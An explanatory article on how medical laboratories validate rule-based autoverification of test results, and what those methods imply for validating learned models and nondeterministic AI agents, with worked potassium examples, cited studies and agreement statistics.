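# What the validation of rule-based laboratory autoverification teaches about validating learned agents

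## How laboratories release results automatically

Autoverification is the use of software to decide whether to send a medical laboratory result to the clinician without human review. Many European texts call it "autovalidation". The software applies fixed rules that laboratory staff have written. If a result passes every rule, the software releases it immediately; otherwise it holds the result for a person to review. Hospital laboratories have worked this way for decades, mostly with high-volume blood and urine tests. Before the software may release any results, staff must validate the rules, which means showing that they are fit for purpose. Laboratories have developed several kinds of evidence for this over the years. Developers of learned models and AI agents now need similar evidence, because their systems also make too many decisions for people to check one by one.

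### From the blood sample to the patient's record

A potassium result begins when a nurse draws blood, labels the tube and sends it to the laboratory. There, a centrifuge separates the cells from the fluid, and an analyser measures potassium in the fluid, along with sodium and the rest of the panel. The result then passes through middleware, the software between the analysers and the laboratory information system. This system is the laboratory's main database, and it forwards finished results to the patient's record. Autoverification rules can run in the middleware or the laboratory information system.

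A technologist or specialist used to approve each result on a screen at this point. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, a Turkish study, lists what the reviewer considers: the patient's age, diagnosis and condition, the times of collection and receipt, warnings from the analyser, dangerously abnormal values, and differences from earlier results. It describes this review as subjective and heavily dependent on experience.

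Manual review also became impractical. The central laboratory at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, tests about 8,000 specimens a day. In a 2022 talk reported by Titus (2022), its co-director Darci Block said that it produced one result per second around the clock, and results came much faster on weekday mornings. Block said that manual review at that speed was so monotonous that it tired the staff and made errors more likely. Staff are also in short supply. US laboratories perform about 14 billion tests a year, according to the trade magazine CLP (2026). The American Society for Clinical Pathology's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025), an account of the society's survey, reports that more than 24,000 laboratory positions open each year, while training programmes graduate about 8,800 students.

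Many of the problems the reviewer looked for arise before the sample reaches the analyser. Red cells contain a lot of potassium, which leaks into the surrounding fluid if the cells burst during a difficult blood draw (haemolysis). Blood taken from an arm with a drip in it may contain drip fluid. Someone may also put the wrong patient's name on the tube (a specimen mix-up). The analyser can work perfectly in all these cases. As Bob Barrett put it in a podcast from ADLM, the Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, results from a contaminated specimen are analytically accurate, but they may not reflect the patient's blood.

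Other errors arise in the measurement. A clot can block the sampling probe, or the concentration can exceed the instrument's measuring range. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) guideline *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006) gives a subtler example. Very fatty blood contains less water per drop, and sodium is dissolved in the water, so an analyser that dilutes the sample before measuring it will report too low a sodium level.

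Errors can also occur after the measurement, in the handling of a result. When a laboratory at Mayo replaced an instrument, the new one sent a different haemolysis message from the one the middleware rules were written to detect. The hold on haemolysed samples stopped working for three tests, and nobody knew until a technologist noticed a result that should not have gone through.

### What the rules check

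Some rules concern the instrument. Staff regularly run control material with a known concentration, and a quality-control rule holds patients' results if the latest control came out wrong. Instrument flags are codes that the analyser attaches to a result, for example to mark low reliability. Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019), in *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, point out that not every flag signals a fault. An "H" may only mean that the value is above the usual range, but a flag for a malfunction must always stop release.

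Rules on sample quality use three indices that the analyser estimates for each specimen: haemolysis, icterus (yellowness from bilirubin) and lipaemia (cloudiness from fat). Each test has its own thresholds because haemolysis that ruins a potassium result leaves many other results usable.

The remaining rules apply to the value of the result. A limit check holds a result outside a set range. A critical-value rule flags results so abnormal that the patient may be in immediate danger. Consistency rules compare tests on the same sample. For example, direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it cannot be higher than the total. A delta check holds a result that differs too much from the patient's earlier one, which may indicate a mix-up.

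The table below puts two potassium samples through a short rule set. The limits are illustrative, and a real laboratory would choose its own.

| Rule | Passes if | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control | latest control within limits | yes | yes |
| Instrument flags | no malfunction flag | none | none |
| Haemolysis index | 100 or below | 12 | **180** |
| Limit check | 3.0 to 6.0 mmol/L | 4.2 | 5.6 |
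| Consistency | not high potassium together with low calcium | calcium normal | calcium normal |
| Delta check | within 1.0 mmol/L of yesterday's result | 4.0 yesterday | 4.9 yesterday |
| Outcome | | release | hold |

The calcium rule exists because some blood tubes contain EDTA, an additive that usually comes as a potassium salt and binds calcium. If a little EDTA gets into the wrong tube, potassium rises and calcium falls.

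Sample B passes five of the six rules, and its potassium of 5.6 is quite possible in a sick patient. The software still holds it, because any single failed rule triggers a hold. In such a case, Mayo's middleware holds only the potassium result and releases the rest of the panel, and the ward gets a request for a fresh sample.

The software releases a result only if it passes every rule. Adding a rule can therefore only turn releases into holds. Some of the newly held results will be wrong ones that the older rules missed, and the rest will be correct ones that now wait for a person. The software can thus err by sending out a wrong result automatically (a false release) or by holding a correct result for review (a false hold).

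Holding a valid result delays it and can mean drawing more blood from the patient. Mayo used to reject 8.1% of its results for AST, an enzyme that doctors use to assess the liver, because of haemolysis, the bursting of red blood cells. Burst cells add AST to the sample, but the addition matters less when the patient's own level is already high, so the laboratory set a haemolysis threshold that rises with the measured AST. Rejections fell to 1.5%, avoiding 708 repeat collections over about a year.

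False releases are harder to count because nobody reviewed the results. One estimate comes from two learned models that Carly Maucione of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues built to detect intravenous (IV) fluid in blood counts. The fluid dilutes the blood and makes the patient look anaemic, so a doctor may order a transfusion. According to HCPLive's *Blending Education, Machine Learning to Detect IV Fluid Contaminated CBCs*, the models found contamination in approximately 2% of counts, and the team estimated that 6–9% of the transfusions that followed may have been unnecessary. Delta checks are not very sensitive to this problem. Maucione acknowledged that no gold standard exists for confirming contamination, so the 2% is only the models' estimate.

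Laboratories usually report the pass rate, the share of results that the software releases, before either error rate. Marquardt and colleagues regard a pass rate of 50% as achievable fairly quickly and rates above 95% as possible. A rule set for thyroid tests in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reached 77.8%. The pass rate measures saved labour. It is not evidence of safety on its own, because a laboratory could reach 100% by deleting its rules.

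### From computer checks to written guidelines

Laboratories were using computers to compare a patient's successive results by the 1970s. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with many if-then rules, followed in the 1990s. One of them, VALAB from France, reviewed whole reports. Elsewhere, laboratory staff tended to write their own rules. At Mayo, a medical technologist built the first middleware rules in about 2000, and others adapted them as the instruments changed.

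CLSI published its first guideline on autoverification, AUTO10, in October 2006. It gives laboratories a method for turning reviewers' reasoning into Boolean logic (statements joined by AND and OR). The guideline does not prescribe limits, and CLSI leaves the choice of rules to the laboratory director. CLSI's definition of autoverification refers to criteria "established, documented, and tested by the medical staff of the laboratory". CLSI no longer revises AUTO10, which Neeley's committee wrote, but keeps it available as technically valid.

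AUTO15, the 2019 guideline by Marquardt and colleagues, extends the method to particular fields, including chemistry, coagulation, haematology and urinalysis. It excludes microbiology, transfusion medicine, molecular testing, tissue pathology and bedside testing. CLSI reviewed the guideline in June 2025 and reaffirmed it without changing the content.

AUTO15 keeps the principle of local design. Some vendors sell ready-made rule sets, but Marquardt and colleagues warn that differences in instruments, software and patients can make these "ineffective and potentially dangerous". For example, a clotting-time limit that suits one combination of analyser, reagent and population may be wrong for another. Evidence that a rule set works at one hospital therefore does not show that it will work at another, so each laboratory has to validate its own.

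### Four properties that people run together

The rules described so far are written down, give the same answer for the same input, change only when someone edits them, and follow paths set in advance. Software called AI may lack any of these features, though not necessarily all, and each missing feature undermines a different part of validation.

A purely learned model gets its decision rule from data, with no rules written by people. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, trained models on 80% of 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand and tested them on the remaining 12,641. A count needed review if, for instance, it contained immature cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's breakdown of white cells differed too much from a manual count. The hospital's existing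 rules held for review 89% of the counts that needed it and 54% of those that did not. The best model, which combines many small decision trees, held 95% of the counts that needed review and 19% of those that did not.

That is a large improvement on both errors, though it was measured on past data from one hospital and without delta checks. The model's sensitivity was 95.04%, almost exactly the researchers' 95% target. They may have picked the cut-off on the test data, which would make the model look slightly better than it is. Once trained, a model of this type is deterministic, so the same blood count always gets the same answer, but it contains no separate, readable rules that a technologist could test one at a time.

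Nondeterministic software can give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one that reads Sample B with the ward notes might hold the potassium result on one run and release it on the next. A laboratory that replays last year's results once and finds no errors has seen only one of the possible outcomes for each result. No laboratory study seems to have measured how much these outputs vary.

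One way to reduce variation between runs is to have a language model write small program functions for clinical questions, as in *CodeClinic* (2026). Functions that get more than 90% of a set of labelled cases right are added to a shared library. The library is then fixed, so each function returns the same output for the same patient on every run. The model that answers the final question still chooses which functions to call, and that choice can vary.

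Software that is deterministic on any given day can still change after release. Suppose that a laboratory buys a contamination detector that runs on the vendor's servers, and the vendor retrains it every quarter. If the laboratory validated the detector in winter, a different version will be making decisions by spring. In its policy brief *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (2026), ADLM notes that hospitals may have limited access to information about modifications to systems already in use. Such silent updates are a risk mainly with software that someone else controls. With drift, the software stays the same while patients or instruments change, so it affects written rules too, as Mayo's new instrument showed.

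Finally, a system may act in several steps. An agent is a language model that reads records, calls software tools and continues until it has finished a task. Given Sample B, it might look up the haemolysis index, read the earlier results, search the medication list for drugs that raise potassium and order a new sample. Written rules can also have several steps. In AUTO10's flow chart for two kidney tests, an unusual ratio between them leads to a repeat on a different instrument and then to a delta check. But a person drew that chart, and a tester can test every branch of it.

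Lotz and Wenzel (2026) argue in *Research with AI Agents* that a laboratory can validate an analyser against reference standards because the analyser's task is fixed. The laboratory can validate each of an agent's tools in the same way, but this does not validate the agent's choice of tools and inputs. Comparing the agent's final decisions with those of human reviewers does not validate those choices either, since an agent can reach the right decision after reading the wrong patient's record.

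### How far laboratories use learned models in 2026

Neale, Wong and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in June, concluded that meaningful clinical use of AI beyond rule-based autoverification "has remained elusive". They attribute this partly to models not being robust enough for the complexity of laboratory data.

Surveys are consistent with this, although they ask about AI of every kind. In ASCP's 2024 survey, 17.4% of respondents reported using any AI in their laboratories, mostly in information systems, quality work and tissue pathology. MLO's *Data analytics in the medical laboratory* (2026), a trade magazine survey of 127 laboratory professionals, found 7% using AI in production, 11% running pilots and 61% with no near-term plans. Learned models that release results can account for only part of the 7%. Written rules are not used everywhere either. Marquardt and colleagues observed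 in 2019 that many North American laboratories did not use autoverification in some or all of the areas where it was plausible.

Research is well ahead of practice. In *Machine learning in pathology and clinical laboratory medicine*, Wang and Li describe learned verification for mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies substances by the mass of their molecules, and count error detection among the most mature uses of machine learning in the laboratory. The models for drip-fluid contamination are among the better tested. Maucione's two scored 0.972 and 0.957 on a common measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, but HCPLive's *Can AI Fix This Hidden Hospital Error?* (2026) still describes the approach as not ready for routine use.

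The main obstacle is that errors are rare. *Prospective and External Validation of an Ensemble Learning Approach* (2025) reports on a similar model for the panel that includes potassium. At an outside hospital, the model caught every contaminated sample in the validation set and correctly passed 98% of the clean ones. But contamination was so uncommon there that false alarms outnumbered true ones. The published figures imply that only about 15 in every 100 flags were right, so a laboratory that held flagged results would mostly be holding correct ones.

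Organisational obstacles also slow deployment. Jansen Seheult of Mayo Clinic told CAP Today that the clinic had ten times more algorithms developed or in development than in production, and that the bottleneck was fitting a model into an existing clinical workflow. In the ASCP survey, laboratories that had explored AI cited limited IT resources, resistance to change and the time validation takes.

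## Testing whether each rule does what it should

Validation of a rule set usually starts with logic testing. Staff enter results for invented patients into the software, run the rules and compare each outcome with the one they expected. This shows whether the software follows the rules as the laboratory wrote them.

*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) gives Croatian laboratories a detailed procedure for testing each rule. For each laboratory test, staff try a value above, below and exactly at every limit. They also simulate absurd and critical values, patients on either side of an age boundary, every instrument flag, a missing result, and samples that break several rules at once. The tester records what the software did in a spreadsheet that lists each case and its expected outcome. During this testing, staff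 must make sure that the software cannot release any real patient's result.

### Listing the cases

Two of the potassium rules from the earlier example illustrate the method. The limit check passes results from 3.0 to 6.0 mmol/L, and the delta check passes results within 1.0 mmol/L of yesterday's.

| Potassium today | Yesterday | Expected outcome | Rule that should cause the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
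| 3.0 | 3.5 | release | |
| 2.9 | 3.5 | hold | limit check |
| 6.0 | 5.5 | release | |
| 6.1 | 5.5 | hold | limit check |
| 4.4 | 3.4 | release | |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | hold | delta check |
| 4.0 | 5.0 | release | |
| 3.9 | 5.0 | hold | delta check |
| 6.5 | 4.0 | hold | both |
| 4.2 | none | release | |

The tester has to check the last column as well as the outcome. If the limit check did not work, a potassium of 6.5 after 4.0 yesterday would still be held because the delta check would catch it, and a tester who looked only at the outcome would mark the case as passed. Each rule therefore needs at least one case that violates only that rule.

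Software can get the case of 4.4 after 3.4 wrong because computers store most decimal fractions as binary approximations. In double-precision arithmetic, 4.4 minus 3.4 comes to 1.0000000000000004. A delta check that compares the unrounded difference with 1.0 would hold a result that the rule allows, and only a test exactly at the limit finds this error.

With two rules, the list can be complete. Today's potassium is too low, acceptable or too high. Compared with yesterday's, it has fallen too far, stayed close or risen too far, or there is no earlier result. That makes 12 combinations, and the software should release the result in two of them. A programmer could even test every possible value. There are 91 potassium results between 1.0 and 10.0 in steps of 0.1, and each can follow any of 91 earlier results or none, which makes 8,372 cases.

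Testing every combination of passes and failures soon becomes impractical as rule sets grow. Each added rule doubles the number of combinations, so 6 rules have 64, 20 have about a million, and 65 have about 37 billion billion. Laboratories rarely need to try them all. Since any failed rule causes a hold, they can show that each rule works by testing one case that passes every rule and, for each rule, one case that fails only that rule. For 65 rules that is 66 cases, plus cases for the values around each limit.

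The shortcut works only if the rules don't affect each other. Mayo's haemolysis threshold for AST rises with the AST result, so a tester has to vary the haemolysis level and the AST result together. Branching rules, such as CLSI's flow chart for the two kidney tests, need a test case for every path, and the number of paths can double with each new branch.

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so each case needs only one run, and the result stands until something changes. Rimac and colleagues recommend checking the system again after any change to the rules or to the measurement of samples, and initially at least once a year. CLSI's guideline likewise has separate sections on updated algorithms, updated software and periodic revalidation. A change outside the rules can also cause a fault, as it did when Mayo's replacement instrument sent an unfamiliar haemolysis message. Rerunning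 the old cases would have exposed that fault only if the new instrument had generated the message, because the rule would still have worked if a tester had typed in the old one.

### How 833 rules fared

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few systems that made rule testing part of routine work. The researchers' laboratories, part of the Chinese company Kingmed, had written 25,487 rules and used them to check 1.1 million test results a day. The validation system had two phases, and the published data cover 833 rules for 30 assays between October 2019 and January 2020.

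In phase one, staff checked whether each rule ran as written. The software labelled every new rule pending. When the rule next applied to a patient's report, a purple block appeared on the reviewer's screen, and the reviewer recorded whether the rule had judged the result correctly. If it had, the rule became active. If not, staff had to delete it and write a new one, because the software did not let anyone edit a rule. The software also deleted any new rule that failed this check within ten days.

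Reviewers made 3,814 of these checks, an average of fewer than five per rule. The rule had let the result pass in 2,230 checks and stopped it in 1,584. Reviewers confirmed 782 rules and deleted 51, or 6.1% of the total (the paper misprints this as 0.06%).

Jin and colleagues attribute 63.3% of the failures to human error, such as typing a capital letter instead of a small one, which stopped a rule from ever giving a warning. Another 24.9% involved special targets, such as microscopy findings on a separate pathology screen, which needed extra code. Errors in the program code made up 8.4%, and software compatibility the remaining 3.4%, including a problem with the precision of number comparisons. These percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of rules out of 51, so they may be percentages of something else. Still, most failures seem to have been mistakes in typing rules that were well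 thought out.

Live patients are a poor substitute for designed cases, though. In one of the examples, a rule holds any result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, of 5 mg/L or more. The patient's result was 1.8, so the rule let it pass, and the reviewer could confirm that this was right. But the rule would also have passed it if someone had typed 50 instead of 5. Only a result of at least 5 but below 50 would reveal that mistake. The laboratory also tested rules before the live checks began, and its time log for hepatitis B lists 130 such tests for 65 rules.

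### Correct rules and complete rules

In phase two, the laboratory looked for what the rules had missed. Reviewers kept approving every report themselves while the software ran a counter for each assay. The counter went up by one whenever the rules found nothing wrong and the reviewer issued the report unchanged. Once the counters for all the assays on a report had passed a target, such as 3,000 or 5,000, the software released the report automatically if the rules found nothing wrong.

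If a reviewer changed a report that the rules had passed, a dialog box prompted them for the reason. If the reason was a malfunctioning rule, an unsuitable limit or a missing rule, the counter returned to zero and automatic release stopped for that assay, even if reviewers had agreed with the rules on the previous 2,999 reports.

Reviewers gave 47 reasons for changes. They cited a missing rule 18 times and an unsuitable limit 15 times, but never a malfunctioning rule. Phase one had evidently removed the malfunctions, but 6 of the 30 assays still had gaps.

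Cortisol is the clearest case. No rule checked the time of sampling, even though the hormone rises and falls over the day and a level that is normal in the morning can be abnormal at midnight. The blood count rules compared a result only with others from the same day, and the acceptable range for urea was too wide. The hepatitis B rules did not cover every combination of the five markers, and the human papillomavirus rules did not include the patient's cell smear. The albumin rules did not specify which measuring system they applied to.

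A rule is correct if it does what its author intended, and a set of rules is complete if it stops every result that a competent reviewer would stop. The cortisol rules were correct but incomplete, because none of them covered sampling time. Logic tests could not have revealed the missing rule, since they only test rules that exist, so somebody had to notice the problem in a real report.

Reviewers may not always have noticed the software's errors. They saw its verdict, in green or red, before they gave their own, and Jin and colleagues warn that people doing such comparisons are prone to inertia. The counter may partly have recorded that nobody objected. Clinicians made no complaints about the more than 3.5 million reports the system issued after the launch, but they could complain only about errors they recognised.

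Completeness also took the most time. Validating the hepatitis B rules on 3,000 reports took 275 hours, down from 452 with manual records. The time saved was in recording and analysing disagreements, and people still spent 240 hours reviewing the reports.

### When nobody wrote the rules

Testers can check almost nothing about a learned model in phase one. They could read the limits in the decision trees of Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol's blood-count model, but those limits came from the training data. Nobody intended them, so there is no expected outcome to compare them with.

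A tester can still probe such a model from outside by taking one sample and raising its haemolysis index step by step until the decision switches from release to hold. This is a test only if the laboratory has specified beforehand where the switch should happen. The switching point may also depend on every other value in the sample, so the shortcut of breaking one rule at a time does not work. Validation must therefore rely mostly on the kind of evidence gathered in phase two, which compares the model's decisions with those of reviewers or with known errors.

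Each of these probes needs only one run if the learned model is fixed and deterministic. With an agent, the same case can produce a different result on the next run, for three reasons.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the output deterministic. Sampling would be the easiest cause of varying output to remove, but many providers no longer let users set the temperature.

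Rounding errors like the one in the delta check also occur inside a language model, and their size depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why that order changes. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same request can therefore give slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference determines which one the model picks, and all the text after that point may change.

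The company demonstrated this by sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

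This kind of arithmetic matters most in unclear cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that, on several types of processor, variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If this carries over to release decisions, an agent would handle obvious cases consistently but borderline cases inconsistently, and the borderline cases are the ones a laboratory most needs to test.

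**Updates.** The silent updates mentioned earlier include changes to safety policies and servers as well as model weights, all made while the address that customers use stays the same (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). A dated version name offers some protection, but perhaps not enough. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) sent identical requests to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026. The pattern of answers had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although none of the nine effects tested had clearly changed on its own. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change, so ordinary variation between runs is an unlikely explanation.

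Providers later retired two of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025 and withdrew a third from the service used for the tests. They gave between zero and six months' notice. A laboratory can fully avoid this only by running its own copy of a model.

### How much the answers vary

The most relevant measurements come from Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. The task was to judge from public documents whether a blood glucose meter met a requirement, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki tested seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, each through two services. Each of the 14 combinations of model and service received the same 70 requests five times a day on two days. Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic alternative, which is a reason for some caution,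 but the design is simple enough for others to repeat.

In 12 of the 14 combinations, at least one request got different answers on different runs. The least consistent was GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's service, whose answers changed on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. Claude Opus 5.5 answered one request "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three.

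Settings meant to make the output deterministic helped little. Eight combinations rejected temperature 0, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at temperature 0, still changed its answer on 4 requests through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's. Turning down the models' reasoning made matters worse in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it.

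A short test could also miss the variation. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same answer in all five runs on each day, but its answers to one or two requests changed between the first day and the second. The evidence the models quoted was less stable than their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer on 11 requests and changed the passages it relied on for 23.

An open model on Suzuki's own server gave identical output in all 700 runs when its calculations were set not to depend on batch size. When Suzuki turned that setting off and sent eight requests at a time, the answer changed on 5 of the 70. Moving a larger set of 776 assessments to a different type of processor changed 34 answers. A laboratory that validates such a system has therefore validated it only on the type of hardware it used.

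Multiple-choice questions seem to produce less variation. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that models chose the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of questions. But a perfectly consistent model can still make many errors. One model that repeated all its answers was right 89% of the time, so it got the same 11% of questions wrong in every run.

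Agents have more opportunities to diverge because they take several steps. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 50 tasks, such as ordering a test or a drug, in a simulated patient record and repeated each task five times. At an ordinary temperature of 0.7, the larger model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all of them. In 26 it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a code, dose or recorded value. One blood pressure was recorded as "118/77" under the code for the upper value, then as 118 under the code for the lower value, and then as 77.

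At a temperature of 0.05, orders still differed in 11 of 21 tasks. In about half of the 43 tasks, the benchmark gave every run the same mark, nearly always a fail, so the differences did not show in the score. These models are far weaker than the best of 2026, and none of them changed the substance of an order in a task that it passed every time, so the rates are weak evidence about stronger agents. But scores alone would not show whether stronger agents vary in the same way.

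### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent wrongly releases a certain contaminated sample 10% of the time. A tester who runs the case once has a 90% chance of recording a success. The chance of seeing the error at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for 5 runs and 95% for 29.

A tester needs 299 runs for the same 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 1% of the time, and 2,995 for one that occurs 0.1% of the time. Suzuki's five runs could exclude only changes with a probability above 45% per run, as the paper acknowledges. A hospital laboratory in Hatay, Turkey, validated its written rules with 720 test cases. Running each case 29 times would take 20,880 runs, and a tester would have to repeat them after every update.

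The formula assumes independent runs. Gemini's changes between days suggest that runs close together may share conditions, so a tester should spread them over different days and server loads.

To estimate how often an agent errs overall, a tester learns more from running 1,000 different cases once each than from running 50 cases 20 times, because in routine use each sample also gets only one decision. Logic testing checks whether the software catches particular dangers, such as EDTA in a potassium sample, every time they occur. Each test case stands for one such danger, so it needs repeated runs.

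In routine use, a laboratory could also run the agent three times on each result and release the result only if all three runs agree. If the agent's errors were independent, one that wrongly releases a result 10% of the time would then do so 0.1% of the time. But if it also holds a correct result 10% of the time, requiring three runs to agree would raise that to 27%. Repetition would not help if the agent misunderstands a case in the same way on every run.

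### Tests and limits that could take over

Repeated runs show whether an agent is consistent on the cases somebody thought of. An invariance test can extend this to cases where nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's surname or the order in which the tests appear, and expects the same decision. If the decision changes, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which.

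In Facchini's study, models decided how much to invest in start-ups, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university differed within each comparison. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs, which used models from five providers. To separate such effects from random variation, Facchini used 216 founder profiles and repeated each 25 times, making 5,400 requests per run. A laboratory that changed one surname once could not tell whether the name or random variation had changed the agent's answer.

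The tester also has to know which details are irrelevant. Facchini does not call the premium for elite universities unfair, since an investor might have economic reasons for it. In a laboratory, the patient's sex affects the normal range of many tests, and a high potassium result means something different on a dialysis ward. An agent that released everything would also pass every invariance test, so the tests need counterparts in which a relevant detail changes and the decision should change too, for example when the haemolysis index of a potassium sample goes from 12 to 180.

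Fixing the model version keeps such evidence valid for longer. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that only one hosting service in its sample, Replicate, identified each version by a code calculated from its content and kept old versions available. A laboratory can instead store an open model on its own server and record the processor and software settings. Open models are often weaker than the best commercial ones, so the laboratory may have to accept more errors in exchange for stability.

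When updates are unavoidable, *Test Before You Deploy* proposes automatically blocking each new version until it passes a set of tests. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of stored cases whose outcome differs between the old and new versions, and inspecting those cases. With a nondeterministic agent, this share is above zero even if nothing has changed. An agent that holds a sample on 10% of runs and releases it on the rest will give different outcomes in 18% of pairs of runs. The laboratory must therefore first measure how often outcomes differ between repeated runs of the old version.

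The strongest protection is to keep the written rules and give the agent no power to override them. The middleware would release a result only if every rule passed and the agent also approved it. Like any added rule, the agent could then only turn releases into holds. The logic tests of the written rules would remain valid even though the agent is nondeterministic.

A fixed rule can also check what the agent reports. Suzuki's system looks up every passage the model quotes and deletes those it cannot find in the source. If no quotation remains, it changes the answer to "Cannot determine". In 776 assessments, the check removed 41 quotations and changed 32 answers. A laboratory could require the agent to state the haemolysis index and earlier results it relied on, and hold the sample if they differ from the database. That would catch many cases where the agent had read the wrong patient's record.

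Such a check has to run outside the agent, and someone must be notified when it blocks an action. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that some of their agents' orders went to an address that the record server would have rejected, but the benchmark reported them to the agent as successful. An agent given that feedback in a real hospital would have no reason to try again.

Written rules can protect only against the errors they describe. A laboratory that adds an agent because its rules are incomplete, as the cortisol rules were, relies on the agent alone to catch the errors the rules don't cover. The rules also stop providing protection if the laboratory wants the agent to reduce false holds, because the agent then has to release results that the rules would have held.

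## Replaying past results and comparing with human reviewers

Before the software releases anything, staff can run a new rule set over the laboratory's archive, which contains cases that nobody thought of when writing the logic tests. The simplest kind of replay counts the stored results that the rules would have released and records which rule would have stopped each of the others. It needs no expert judgement, so it can cover millions of results, but it does not measure whether the decisions were right. To check that, a laboratory also asks specialists to judge some of the same reports and counts the disagreements. Rimac and colleagues make this comparison mandatory in their Croatian recommendations.

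### Setting limits from stored results

In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022), the hospital laboratory in Hatay first ran its 720 simulated results through the middleware to check the logic, then replayed real results from July 2019 to May 2020. The abstract gives a total of 3,188,095 results in 194,520 reports, but the methods section and pass rates use 2,025,948 results from 30 tests.

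The researchers compared three ways of setting the limit check. The first and narrowest set of limits used the manufacturers' reference ranges, which cover the values expected in healthy people. The second widened each range by the total allowable error, the largest measurement error acceptable for that test. The third used the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the laboratory's own 2019 results, after excluding outliers. The pass rates were 77%, 83% and 85%, respectively.

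Pass rates for individual tests differed much more than these averages. For LDL cholesterol, the pass rate was 42% with the reference range and 93% with the percentiles. For potassium, it rose only from 64% to 68%, so rules other than the limit check must have caused most of the potassium holds. With the second set of limits, limit checks accounted for 41% of all holds and critical values for 2%. A replay like this shows a laboratory which rule it would have to relax to save the most work.

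Percentile limits, however, partly determine their own pass rate. A range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile holds back about 4% of each test's results for review, whether all of those results are wrong or none are. The method therefore directly controls the review workload but not the number of errors released. If the archive contains many contaminated samples, the range will widen and let them through.

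Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai adopted percentile limits because its old limits held too many reports for manual review. Since 2012 it had used 359 rules for 60 tests, and experienced staff had chosen the limit checks. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 113,956 reports from early 2017 to set most limit checks at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For delta checks, it used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the change between a patient's successive results within three months. The new delta check for ALT, a liver enzyme, passes any change between a fall of 57% and a rise of 285%.

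They also added 69 rules, which would normally mean more held results, but they changed the workflow too. A result now skips the limit check if the patient has an earlier result to compare it with, and skips the delta check if both results are within the reference range.

Zhu and colleagues replayed 2,246,697 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals through the old and new systems. The pass rate rose at every hospital, with relative increases of 19% to 51%. The hospital with the lowest pass rate had the smallest increase, which grew to 49% when the researchers recalculated the delta limits from that hospital's own data. This supports the CLSI principle that each laboratory should set its own limits, at least where workload is concerned.

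### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

In Hatay, two medical biochemists, two research assistant doctors and three technicians each judged the same 328 reports. The software had released 255 of them and held 73. The first reviewer's decisions compare with the software's as follows.

| | Software released | Software held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer would release | 243 | 27 | 270 |
| Reviewer would hold | 12 | 46 | 58 |
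| Total | 255 | 73 | 328 |

The two agreed on 243 + 46 = 289 reports, or 88.1%. Some of this agreement would occur even if they decided at random, because both released most reports. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewer released 82.3% of the reports and the software 77.7%, so by chance both would release 0.823 × 0.777 = 63.95% and both would hold 0.177 × 0.223 = 3.95%. Chance agreement is therefore 67.9%. Observed agreement was 88.1%, so kappa is (0.881 − 0.679) / (1 − 0.679) = 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

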